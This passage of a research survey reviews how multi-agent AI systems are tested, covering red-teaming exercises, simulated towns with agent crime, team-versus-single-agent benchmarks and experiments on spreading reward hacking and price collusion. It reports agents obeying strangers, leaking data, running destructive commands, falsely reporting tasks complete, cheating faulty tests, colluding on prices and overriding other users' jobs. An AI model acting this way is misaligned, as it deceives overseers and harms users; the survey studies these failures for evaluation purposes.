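The examiner can also repeat the experiment with one link changed, so that the tester gets its specification from the coder instead of the planner. The tester would then compare the page with the same damaged text and would probably catch far fewer faults, although neither agent has changed. Component tests can't show this difference because they give each agent its specification directly.

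Delays and altered text test other weaknesses. If the examiner delays the tester's report by ten minutes, the coder may treat the silence as approval, or the planner may start a second tester whose report contradicts the first. If the examiner changes "members" to "visitors" in the specification, every later step can succeed even if the page is wrong. Plausible corruption like this deserves more attention than crashes, because many of the failures in *MAESTRO* raised no error.

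Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which a plausible error spread through a group of agents that shared a file system. One agent asked another to use a contact list that did not exist. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts, and the others took the file as evidence that a real list had recently become corrupted. The whole group then tried to recover it, although people repeatedly told them that there had never been a list.

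Fault injection tests only the faults somebody thought of, and only where software can intercept a message. It measures what happens after a fault, not how often it occurs. If a line goes missing in one job out of 200, the 16 extra percentage points amount to 0.08% of all jobs, but the one-in-200 rate has to come from another source.

### Red teaming in a live laboratory

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In a live laboratory, a group of people are free to try anything on running agents with working accounts, and this produces a set of documented cases. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most detailed exercises of this kind, from February 2026.

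The researchers set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects a language model to messaging, memory and scheduled tasks. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, files for long-term memory, access to the chat service Discord, and a shell that could run any command on the machine. The agents could also rewrite their own instructions. The researchers first told the agents to send greeting emails to members of the laboratory. Then, over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

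The participants found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands, wasted resources in loops and accepted false identities. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the machine showed that it was not. One agent agreed to keep a stranger's secret but had no tool for deleting the email that contained it. The agent reset its whole email account, after the stranger had approved this twice, and lost access to its own mail.

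Five further attempts failed. For instance, agents refused to help forge emails or to tamper with data, and in one case they coordinated with each other over a suspicious request.

Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such failures occur. One counterexample can prove that a weakness exists, whereas showing that a system is robust takes much more evidence. This is a sound argument for the method, but it means that the ten breaches don't give a failure rate and can't be compared with ten breaches in another laboratory, where the attackers may have been more skilled or had more time.

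Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they gave untrusted people direct access to the agents' chat channels, against OpenClaw's security guidance. People started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run until a software update during the study. The exercise therefore shows more about how agents behave when people attack them than about what agents do to each other when left alone. Some of the failures are not emergent in the sense used here. A component test with one agent and one persistent stranger could have exposed the reset email account, but not the spread of unsafe practices between agents.

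### Validity and testing in stages

Reid and colleagues organise their 2025 report around validity, meaning whether a test measures what its users think it measures and supports the conclusion they draw. They adopt five kinds of validity from research on measurement. Content validity requires a test to cover the relevant cases. A test that uses only clubs with a single court, for example, leaves out many ways of double-booking. Criterion validity requires results to predict something known independently. For example, configurations with more faults in the sandbox should also draw more complaints from real clubs.

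Construct validity is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. Reid and colleagues give the example of a coordination score that counts messages expressing agreement. The booking-page team could score very well on it if the tester had stopped checking. External validity is whether a result carries over to other settings. Consequential validity concerns the harm from relying on a test that turns out to be wrong, which is much greater when the test misses leaked phone numbers than when it misses an ugly page.

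No test is likely to do well on all five, so Reid and colleagues recommend four stages with increasing exposure to real harm: simple simulations, a sandbox, a pilot with few users and extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. Each stage tests the results of the one before. If the simulation predicted faulty pages in 3% of runs and the sandbox produces 12%, the examiner should find out why before any club gets a page. A pilot can also mislead, because the extra overseers may quietly fix coordination failures that will return once they leave.

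The scheme works best for failures that appear early and at small scale. It offers less protection against failures that need thousands of agents or months of accumulated memory, because the system is already in full use by the time they appear. Reid and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that a wide validity gap remains between what developers evaluate before deployment and what happens afterwards. They add that many agent systems never get beyond the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. They raise the alternative of treating an agent somewhat like an apprentice and letting evidence accumulate over time, though unlike an apprentice, an agent cannot answer for what it does.

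### Crime in a simulated town

In 2026, simulations of a small town brought the question of external validity into the news. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town with ten agents and more than 40 locations. The company Emergence AI built it to study agents over weeks. The agents have over 120 tools, which let them move, talk, vote, trade, punch, steal and set fire to buildings. Written rules forbid theft, violence, arson and deception. An agent dies if it runs out of energy or if the others vote to remove it.

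Emergence AI ran five such towns for 15 simulated days each, with the same roles and rules but different models. The crime counts below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's web page about the experiment.

| Model behind the agents | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |
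| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

The crime totals don't account for how long each town lasted, and they leave out other problems. The Grok town lasted only about four days, so it had roughly 46 crimes a day, the same rate as the Gemini town over 15 days. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime, but its agents all died within a week because they failed to do what survival required. In the Claude town, Akkil and colleagues verified 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits while hiding its own, the most of any town. They also put the mixed town's crimes at 237, well below the web page's figure.

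Emergence AI defends such long simulations by comparing ordinary tests to exams, which are short and tidy and can't reveal what builds up over weeks. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* repeats this argument, which is fair, since memory and mutual influence need time. The company also released its prompts and logs, ran each configuration several times with broadly similar outcomes, and stated that it was making no causal claims about the models. Even so, the simulation's creators wrote in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026) that over long periods agents sometimes find ways around "intended guardrails".

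The paper defines a crime as a punch, theft or arson that an agent successfully carries out, though Gizmodo complained that the experiment did not seem to define crime. A more serious problem is that crimes in the town went unpunished. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) points out that an agent could report a crime at the police station, but the report had no effect. The company did this deliberately, to study rules without enforcement. The result therefore applies best to deployments where agents can use a harmful tool and only a written instruction forbids it. Some real deployments are like that, including the agents with shell access in *Agents of Chaos*, but many are not.

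Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town from the released material and ran it 79 times, using only Grok agents. Runs with identical rules varied widely. In one of their four studies, a single agent committed between 86% and 100% of all crimes, and they say its prompt instigated them. If something similar happened in the original Grok town, it would be misleading to say that "a population turned to crime" when the crimes followed from one character's script. Two of the three authors designed the protocol that the paper recommends for preventing such crimes, so their praise of it should be treated with caution, but the finding that one agent committed most of the crimes doesn't depend on the protocol's merits.

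These findings also weaken the most interesting claim about the original towns, that an agent's conduct depends on its neighbours. Akkil and colleagues report that Claude agents committed no crimes in a town of their own but three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town, all by one agent. The share of Grok agents' actions that were crimes fell from 4.6% in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, so the roles most inclined to crime could have gone to other models. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep each agent's role and model fixed, change only its neighbours, and repeat the run many times.

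The experiment also cannot establish emergence, because Akkil and colleagues compared groups only with other groups and never put an agent in the town alone. Although a lone agent could not punch anyone, it could still burn down the library, so the comparison was possible for some behaviours. The towns do show that models can behave very differently under identical written rules, which is a good reason to test the model one intends to use. They provide no estimate of how often agents will steal or destroy things in a company's own systems.

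### The state of the evidence

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) mapped 262 papers on validating agent systems, published between 2019 and March 2026, and sorted them by main concern. Behaviour was the main concern of 105 papers, and only 14 focused on validity over time, such as whether an agent still behaves acceptably after its memory or workflow has changed. Research on multi-agent validation relied mainly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring.

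Mirto and colleagues find that agents break the assumptions behind ordinary software tests: that the same input gives the same result, that evidence about the parts supports claims about the whole, that engineers can state requirements precisely, that test conditions can stand in for real ones, and that a system found correct before release will stay correct. Benchmarks make systems comparable, but they are poorly suited to testing some of these assumptions. Repeating a fixed set of tasks can measure variation in results, but it is much less informative about a changing environment or the tester's notes after forty booking pages.

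The survey counts papers without assessing their quality, so a heavily studied area may still have weak evidence. One reviewer screened the papers, and part of the search used terms tailored to the survey's categories, which may have affected the proportions. Four-fifths of the papers date from 2025 or 2026, so the gaps could close quickly.

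## Does a team of agents do better or worse than one agent?

The group effect is the team's score minus the score of a single agent that does the same job. If the booking-page team delivers a sound page in 70% of runs and one agent alone does so in 60%, the group effect is +10 percentage points. The group effect differs from emergence, which depends on whether tests of the parts predicted the team's result. A pipeline of five independent steps that succeeds 77% of the time, as its component tests predict, has no emergent failures. But if one agent succeeds at the whole job 85% of the time, the group effect is −8 points.

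### What the baseline has to match

The sign of the group effect can depend on what the single agent gets to work with. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and token use is the usual measure of cost. Suppose the team uses 3 million tokens per page and its planner can read the club's booking rules. An examiner might compare it with any of these baselines (the numbers are invented):

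| What the single agent gets | Team | One agent | Group effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens, no rules | 70% | 60% | +10 points |
| 3 million tokens, no rules | 70% | 75% | −5 points |
| 3 million tokens and the rules | 70% | 80% | −10 points |

The group effect also depends on where the team and the single agent search. Suppose the team searches all of the club's software and finds 30 faults, 10 of them in the payment code, while a single agent told to search only the payment code finds 12. The group effect is +18 faults overall but −2 in the payment code, which is the only code both searched.

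The best baseline depends on the decision. A club that needs its web page tonight may accept a higher bill if several coding agents working in parallel finish sooner. But a difference between a team and a single agent means little unless the evaluator states what was held equal between them.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well as a team with the same information. Let C be everything the single agent can see, and M the messages a team derives from C and passes on. Anyone who has C could write M and then continue exactly as the team would, so the best possible use of C can't be worse than the best possible use of M.

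Real models don't make the best possible use of C. They overlook details in long inputs, so a team that filters the material can do better than one agent, as Tran and Kiela accept. The argument also doesn't account for the computation needed to use C well, or for new information that agents gather with tools.

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require linking several facts, giving teams and single agents the same limit on reasoning tokens. With a limit of 100 tokens, a team working in sequence averaged 36% and a single agent 29%. With 500 tokens, the team averaged 38% and the single agent 39%. At every limit above 100, the single agent was best or statistically tied with the best. Equal limits didn't guarantee equal use, because Gemini models produced more visible reasoning when a team's calls shared the limit than when one agent had all of it.

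### Work that divides and work that doesn't

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and MIT (2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team, all using the same prompts and tools. In the independent team, the agents never communicate and a program joins their outputs. The centralised team has an orchestrator, the agents in the decentralised team debate each other, and the hybrid team combines an orchestrator with messages between peers. The researchers ran 180 configurations on four benchmarks and later added two benchmarks, bringing the total to 260 configurations. The table gives average success rates across models.

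| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
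| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

Kim and colleagues report that teams of agents scored between 81% higher and 70% lower than a single agent, relative to the single agent's score. In percentage points, the largest gain was 28 and the largest loss was 40, so the loss was bigger.

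Records of individual runs suggest why the results differ so much. In the finance tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third examined operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

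It is less clear that the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues write that they matched reasoning tokens at an average of 4,800 per task. But the single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralised team could take 45 between them. The centralised team averaged 28 turns and the single agent 7, and Kim and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. If the teams did have larger budgets, this may explain part of their gain in finance, but it can't explain their loss in PlanCraft.

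Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule was correct for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Part of this success may be an artefact, because the group effect is calculated by subtracting the single agent's score from the team's. A single agent that scores high by luck can therefore both cross the threshold and make the team look worse. Each combination had only 20 tasks, so each score was uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes the threshold as a practical selection rule and not a universal principle.

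The main study used models that have since been replaced, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues also tested three later models, which are no longer current either, but only on BrowseComp-Plus. The best team beat the single agent by 3 points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 points with both Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. These margins somewhat overstate the teams' advantage, because the best of the four teams was picked after the results were in. The study's formula had predicted that the hybrid team would do best with all three models, but that team didn't do best with any of them.

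Adding agents helps only up to a point. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in web development, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as the team grew.

### Two coders in one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives pairs of coding agents 652 tasks based on real open-source software. Each agent must add a different feature to the same code. The features are compatible but usually require changes in the same places. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent adds both features.

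On average, pairs of agents succeeded at least 30% less often than solo agents, in relative terms. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leading models at the time, succeeded on 25% of tasks in pairs, about half their solo rate.

The solo and paired conditions differed in more than the number of agents. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair presumably had twice the solo allowance, but the solo agent read both feature descriptions while each partner read only its own. Dividing the information doesn't seem to be the main problem, since Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three.

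Pairs of agents using the best models failed about half the time, even when each agent could add its own feature alone. Tests of the individual agents would have predicted few of these failures, so most are emergent relative to those tests.

Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. In one failed run, the two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs closely. The most common cause of failure, in 42% of them, was that one agent clearly described its work and the other acted as if that work didn't exist.

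In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each extra agent also brought an extra feature, some of this drop would be expected because more features had to work. If each feature independently succeeded 83% of the time, all of them would succeed 69% of the time with two features, 57% with three and 47% with four, but the larger teams did worse than that.

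A later model showed the same gap. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 26 of 47 CooperBench tasks alone and 13 as an ordinary pair. With the paper's own system, also called Relic, the pair solved 28. After repeated problems, the agents propose working rules, such as having a second agent review every change to a shared interface, and software enforces the rules the group adopts. Relic made up for the loss, but a two-task difference is too small to show that the pair was better than one agent.

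Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If no agent can pass the broken tasks, they lower the solo and pair scores by the same proportion. In that case, the finding that pairs do about half as well as single agents could still be correct, even though the 25% success rate would be too low.

In Relic's main experiment, two eight-agent teams did better than a single agent on longer software projects. The single agent completed 8% of the groups of related acceptance tests, while one team completed 16% but used 13 times as many tokens. The other team completed 14% with only 26% more tokens than the single agent, so the extra tokens are unlikely to explain most of its gain. But this team also had software that chose its agents' next actions, which the single agent lacked, so the gain may not come from having more agents.

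### One agent per person

The CooperBench agents in effect worked for one employer, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different people and compete for something those people share. It compares a team in which each user has their own agent against a single coordinator agent that receives all the users' requests. The study covers 77 scenarios in four environments, and 74 of them, from three of the environments, make up the MAMUBench benchmark. It includes Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, which are newer than the models that Kim and colleagues and Khatua and colleagues tested.

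The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the team's agents could message each other. The first two rows show the value of completed work as a share of the best achievable. The third shows the share of urgent patients who were seen in time and where the patients they displaced also got new appointments. In the last environment, the outcome is whether the group's order or booking honours one member's specific request.

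| Environment | Coordinator | Team | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a token budget that is too small for all their jobs | 64% | 30% | An extra agent that leads the others |
| Developers need changes merged before a deadline | 92% | 81% | Telling the agents the priority order |
| Urgent patients need places in a full clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | Stricter booking instructions |
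| Friends share a food order or a trip | About twice the team's rate | | Blocking checkout until the agent has read its messages |

With the shared token budget, no agent took charge of deciding which jobs mattered most, and many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%. Adding a leader that ranked jobs by value raised the performance of Claude teams above the coordinator's with four or eight users, but not with sixteen.

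A group of agents can also score well while harming individual users. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it.

In the clinic, Opus 5's agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Removing the agents' messaging tool but keeping the shared patient notes raised success from 70% to 81% on the runs available for both conditions. The best set of instructions told agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call. With these instructions, the team reached 95% and did better than the coordinator. The coordinator did not have the extra instructions, so the result shows how to improve the team, but it doesn't establish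 that a team is better than a coordinator.

The shared orders failed for a more mechanical reason, which is that the agent placing the order often had not yet read the user's request. The request had been sent to that agent in at least 94% of completed runs, but it was in the agent's context at checkout in only 47% to 67% of them. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with various changes. With Opus 5, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of them. Allowing only a lead agent to check out rescued 47%, about the same as the 46% that succeeded when rerun with no change.

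The coordinator has every request in one context, so the comparison doesn't give it and each separate agent the same information. It measures what users lose by having separate agents, including losses from passing information between them. People who don't know each other may be unable or unwilling to hand everything to one coordinator. In that case, the result is more useful for deciding what rules a shared calendar or checkout should enforce than for choosing between the two designs.

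### 266 vulnerabilities and a bad game

Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) show that a headline number can easily mislead. In the first, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security vulnerabilities. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and chose where to look, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 vulnerabilities, compared with 21 found by independent agents that were each assigned a section of code.

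The coordinating agents used 27 million tokens and the independent agents 6.5 million. The coordinating agents therefore found about 9.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens against 3.2, which reduces their advantage from thirteenfold to threefold. Roughly half of their 266 vulnerabilities were outside the core directories to which the independent agents were confined. Counting only those in the core directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. By a rough calculation, the coordinating agents still found more, with about 133 vulnerabilities in 27 million tokens, or 4.9 per million against 3.2. But the independent agents found only 21 vulnerabilities, and this was a single comparison, so chance could account for much of the remaining difference.

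Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared on both lists, so the independent agents found nine that the larger group missed. The freedom to search elsewhere may be a benefit of the coordinated method, since its agents went where they expected to find the most vulnerabilities and built tools for particular kinds of flaw. To test whether coordination produced that benefit, Anthropic would have to give independent agents the same freedom and the same 27 million tokens.

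An agent's mistakes can disrupt other agents' work more in software development than in a search for vulnerabilities, where one agent's miss doesn't affect the others' searches. Anthropic therefore also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The agents proposed changes to the shared code through pull requests, which take effect only once someone merges them. Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that were merged and the amount of code sharing.

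Anthropic measures code sharing by taking the proportion of each file that other agents wrote and weighting it by how much of the file the agent itself wrote. Suppose the coder wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 lines in another. Other agents wrote 10% of the first file and 90% of the second, so the coder's score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that works only in its own files scores zero. Each group's figure is its median agent's score.

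In groups of 80, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few. They worked in the same files, but their changes often conflicted and they abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, largely by staying out of each other's files. A high merge rate alone doesn't show good teamwork, because 80 agents that ignore each other could have nearly all their changes merged if they worked in separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

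Low code sharing isn't necessarily bad, since dividing up the files is a sensible way to avoid conflicts, and some successful CooperBench pairs did this. It becomes a problem when the separate pieces don't fit together, which neither measure can detect. Every version of the game was poor, with a baffling interface and a speed that made it unplayable for people. Anthropic reports no game built by a single agent, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the groups did better or worse than one agent would have.

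## Tests for cheating, collusion and conflict in groups of agents

An agent that cheats after its teammates have cheated may be copying them, or it may be responding to the same temptation. Examiners can rarely tell which from the record of an ordinary run. Anderson points out, for instance, that the OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have found the hidden message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. To isolate the group's influence, an examiner keeps the model, instructions and task fixed and changes only what the agent sees of the other agents.

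Suppose the booking-page team has two coders who share a folder, and the examiner gives the second coder the same job 200 times. In 100 randomly chosen runs, the folder contains a program that the first coder wrote without cheating. In the other 100, it contains a program that detects the tester's check and returns the answer needed to pass. If the second coder cheats in 5 of the first 100 runs and 60 of the others, the folder's contents caused the difference, because nothing else differed systematically.

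This is still a component test, which measures how one agent responds to a cheat. Measuring how often cheats arise and how far they spread requires a test with live agents.

### A test that no honest program can pass

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies reward hacking, which means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. Vaid ran 17 experiments using planted material and live teams. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in. Vaid preregistered every experiment, fixing its design, sample size and predictions before running it.

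Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong answer in its visible tests. A test might require an addition program to return 6 when given 2 and 3, so every correct program would fail it. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests or writing special cases for them. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the faulty test. A cheating agent might add a line that returns 6 for those inputs.

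OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna cheated in 4 of 60 cases (7%) when working alone. Vaid then put the same model in teams of 4 and 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a file with the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

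The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the influence of teammates. In a live team, cheats turn up mostly on problems where cheating is tempting, so the agents that saw a cheat were probably also working on those problems. Unlike the lone agents, the teams were also given a sentence stating that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 133 of 408 agents (33%) already cheated. Vaid traced this to the extra sentence. Lone agents that received it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members with an empty file and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The first cheats therefore came from the instructions, and a component test with the team's exact instructions would have revealed them.

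Planting cheats avoids both problems. In one experiment, Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file, with 78 agents in each condition. The table gives the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | No cheat in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For GPT-5.6-luna, the first accepted cheat added 52 percentage points, well short of the 87-point gap between 7% and 94% but still a very large effect. The effect is only partly social. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when it appeared as a teammate's work. Testing a single agent with an invented history could therefore have revealed most of the effect, but a standard test of the agent includes no such history.

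### Approval, method and warnings

An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns a method that works and also has reason to think the system tolerates it. Vaid separated these two effects by showing agents identical code with different labels. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%, so approval affects how often agents cheat. Telling agents that the test was faulty also reduced cheating, from 86% to 44% with GPT-4.1 but only from 95% to 81% with GPT-5.6-luna.

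Agents also copied cheats that the system had rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared file (34%) cheated themselves. A test of the reviewer alone would have given it a nearly perfect score. The cheats spread because the file left rejected code visible, which is a fault of the environment. Vaid suggests testing whether removing the rejected code stops the spread, and recommends that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

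Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had marked a cheat as accepted. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat they could see had no label, and 82% if it was marked as accepted. A second warning reduced cheating further. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

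Agents that see a cheat accepted on one problem can be more likely to cheat on later ones. When agents were given a new problem and an empty file within the same conversation, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore depended on the earlier conversation, and a test that restarts the agent for every problem would miss it.

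### One cheater among 256 agents

Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating could spread. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code.

On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest, but neighbours influence one another, so these observations aren't independent. On a second problem, no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions. There were only two problems and their results were opposite, so the 30% isn't a general estimate of how far cheating spreads.

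An examiner could measure how often an agent cheats with zero, one or two cheating neighbours, use those rates to simulate the network in an ordinary program, and compare the forecast with the live run. Any difference would be emergent relative to those measurements. Seeing honest teammates fail might cause such a difference. After seeing six of them fail the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none of the agents that had an empty file.

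### Which models copy

Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This is good evidence about one model on this kind of problem. The findings about labels and warnings come mostly from GPT-5.6-luna, which accounts for four-fifths of the agents.

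Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* and found that models from the same two companies ranked in the opposite order. They trained small open-weight models until the models cheated on programming problems, then gave other models the cheating programs as reference material for different problems. One trained model usually added a configuration file that made the testing software report failures as passes, and another usually stopped it early with a signal that meant success.

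Hu and colleagues counted a new program as a copied cheat only if it contained a known cheating mechanism, passed the flawed check and failed a stricter one. The table shows how often this happened when an agent received five reference programs.

| Model that saw the cheats | Configuration file | Early stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 14% |
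| Claude Opus 5 | 16% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Vaid tested none of the fourteen models that Hu and colleagues exposed to cheats, and the cheats also differ. Hu and colleagues think the configuration file spread more easily than the early stop because it looks like an ordinary part of a testing setup, while the early stop has no visible connection to the problem. In their study, a model's rate can vary about fivefold with the form of the cheat, so a ranking based on one kind of cheat may not hold for another.

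Hu and colleagues note that a low rate can also mean that a model failed to recognise or carry out the cheat. This might explain the near-zero rates of several small models, but it is less likely to explain GPT-5.5's low rate. It is also unlikely to explain Claude Opus 5.5's low rate in Vaid's experiments, because that model identified the faulty test each time.

Hu and colleagues found some effects that appear only when several agents work in sequence. They passed work along chains in which the original cheater contributed only to the first step. Across all the problems, honest solutions gradually replaced the cheats, but on hard problems, where honest solutions were scarce, cheating persisted in several chains. With Gemini 3.1 Pro it increased, and the justifications for stopping early written in the code became more frequent and more persuasive. An agent that assigned work to others also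 came to favour the cheating agents, although it didn't cheat itself. With code review, fewer cheats got through, but some genuine solutions were rejected too.

Neither study shows how often a first cheat arises in practice. Hu and colleagues trained their cheaters, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Cheats did arise without planting in the live teams, but the test there was incorrect, and agents could pass it only by cheating.

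### Agreeing on prices

Collusion is harder to assess than cheating, which the instructions forbade, because each colluding agent may be doing exactly what its user asked. In its August 2026 experiments, which also included the fantasy game, Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, a standard model of competition in which sellers of the same product set prices and customers buy from the cheapest. In economic theory, sellers with equal costs undercut one another until the price is close to cost. All the agents paid a wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit.

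When the agents had a private channel, they colluded. In the first round, one argued that a price war would destroy everyone's margin and offered to divide the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public list of offers.

The first result is clear from the messages, but the second could have causes other than collusion. Sellers who can see each other's prices may match them to avoid losing customers, and copies of one model with the same costs may independently choose the same price. The price level also matters, since ten agents that all charge 10.01 are competing fiercely, and Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost the prices stayed. An examiner could hide the public list to see whether the prices still coincide, or replace half of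 the agents with a different model.

In a component test, the examiner could send one agent a scripted proposal for a minimum price and record whether it accepts, refuses or reports the offer. This would measure the agent's willingness to collude, but not whether a group reaches and keeps an agreement. The instructions are partly responsible for the collusion, because an agent told only to maximise profit has no stated reason to refuse. Repeating the game with an explicit ban on price agreements, as Vaid did with cheating, would show how much of the collusion comes from the agents themselves.

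### Copies that make the same choice

Agents built on the same model also make similar choices when nobody gains from it. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop that gave no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, more than half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

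Component tests can predict name collisions between agents well. If one agent picks the same name in about 60% of 30 separate runs, about 18 of 30 copies should collide when they start together, so the collision isn't emergent. A test that scores only whether each choice is reasonable will miss the problem, because the name is reasonable for any one agent. The fault is mainly in the configuration, which gave identical agents identical contexts. Anthropic expects more variety in real deployments, where agents have different histories and often different models.

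Similar behaviour does more damage when agents share a scarce resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

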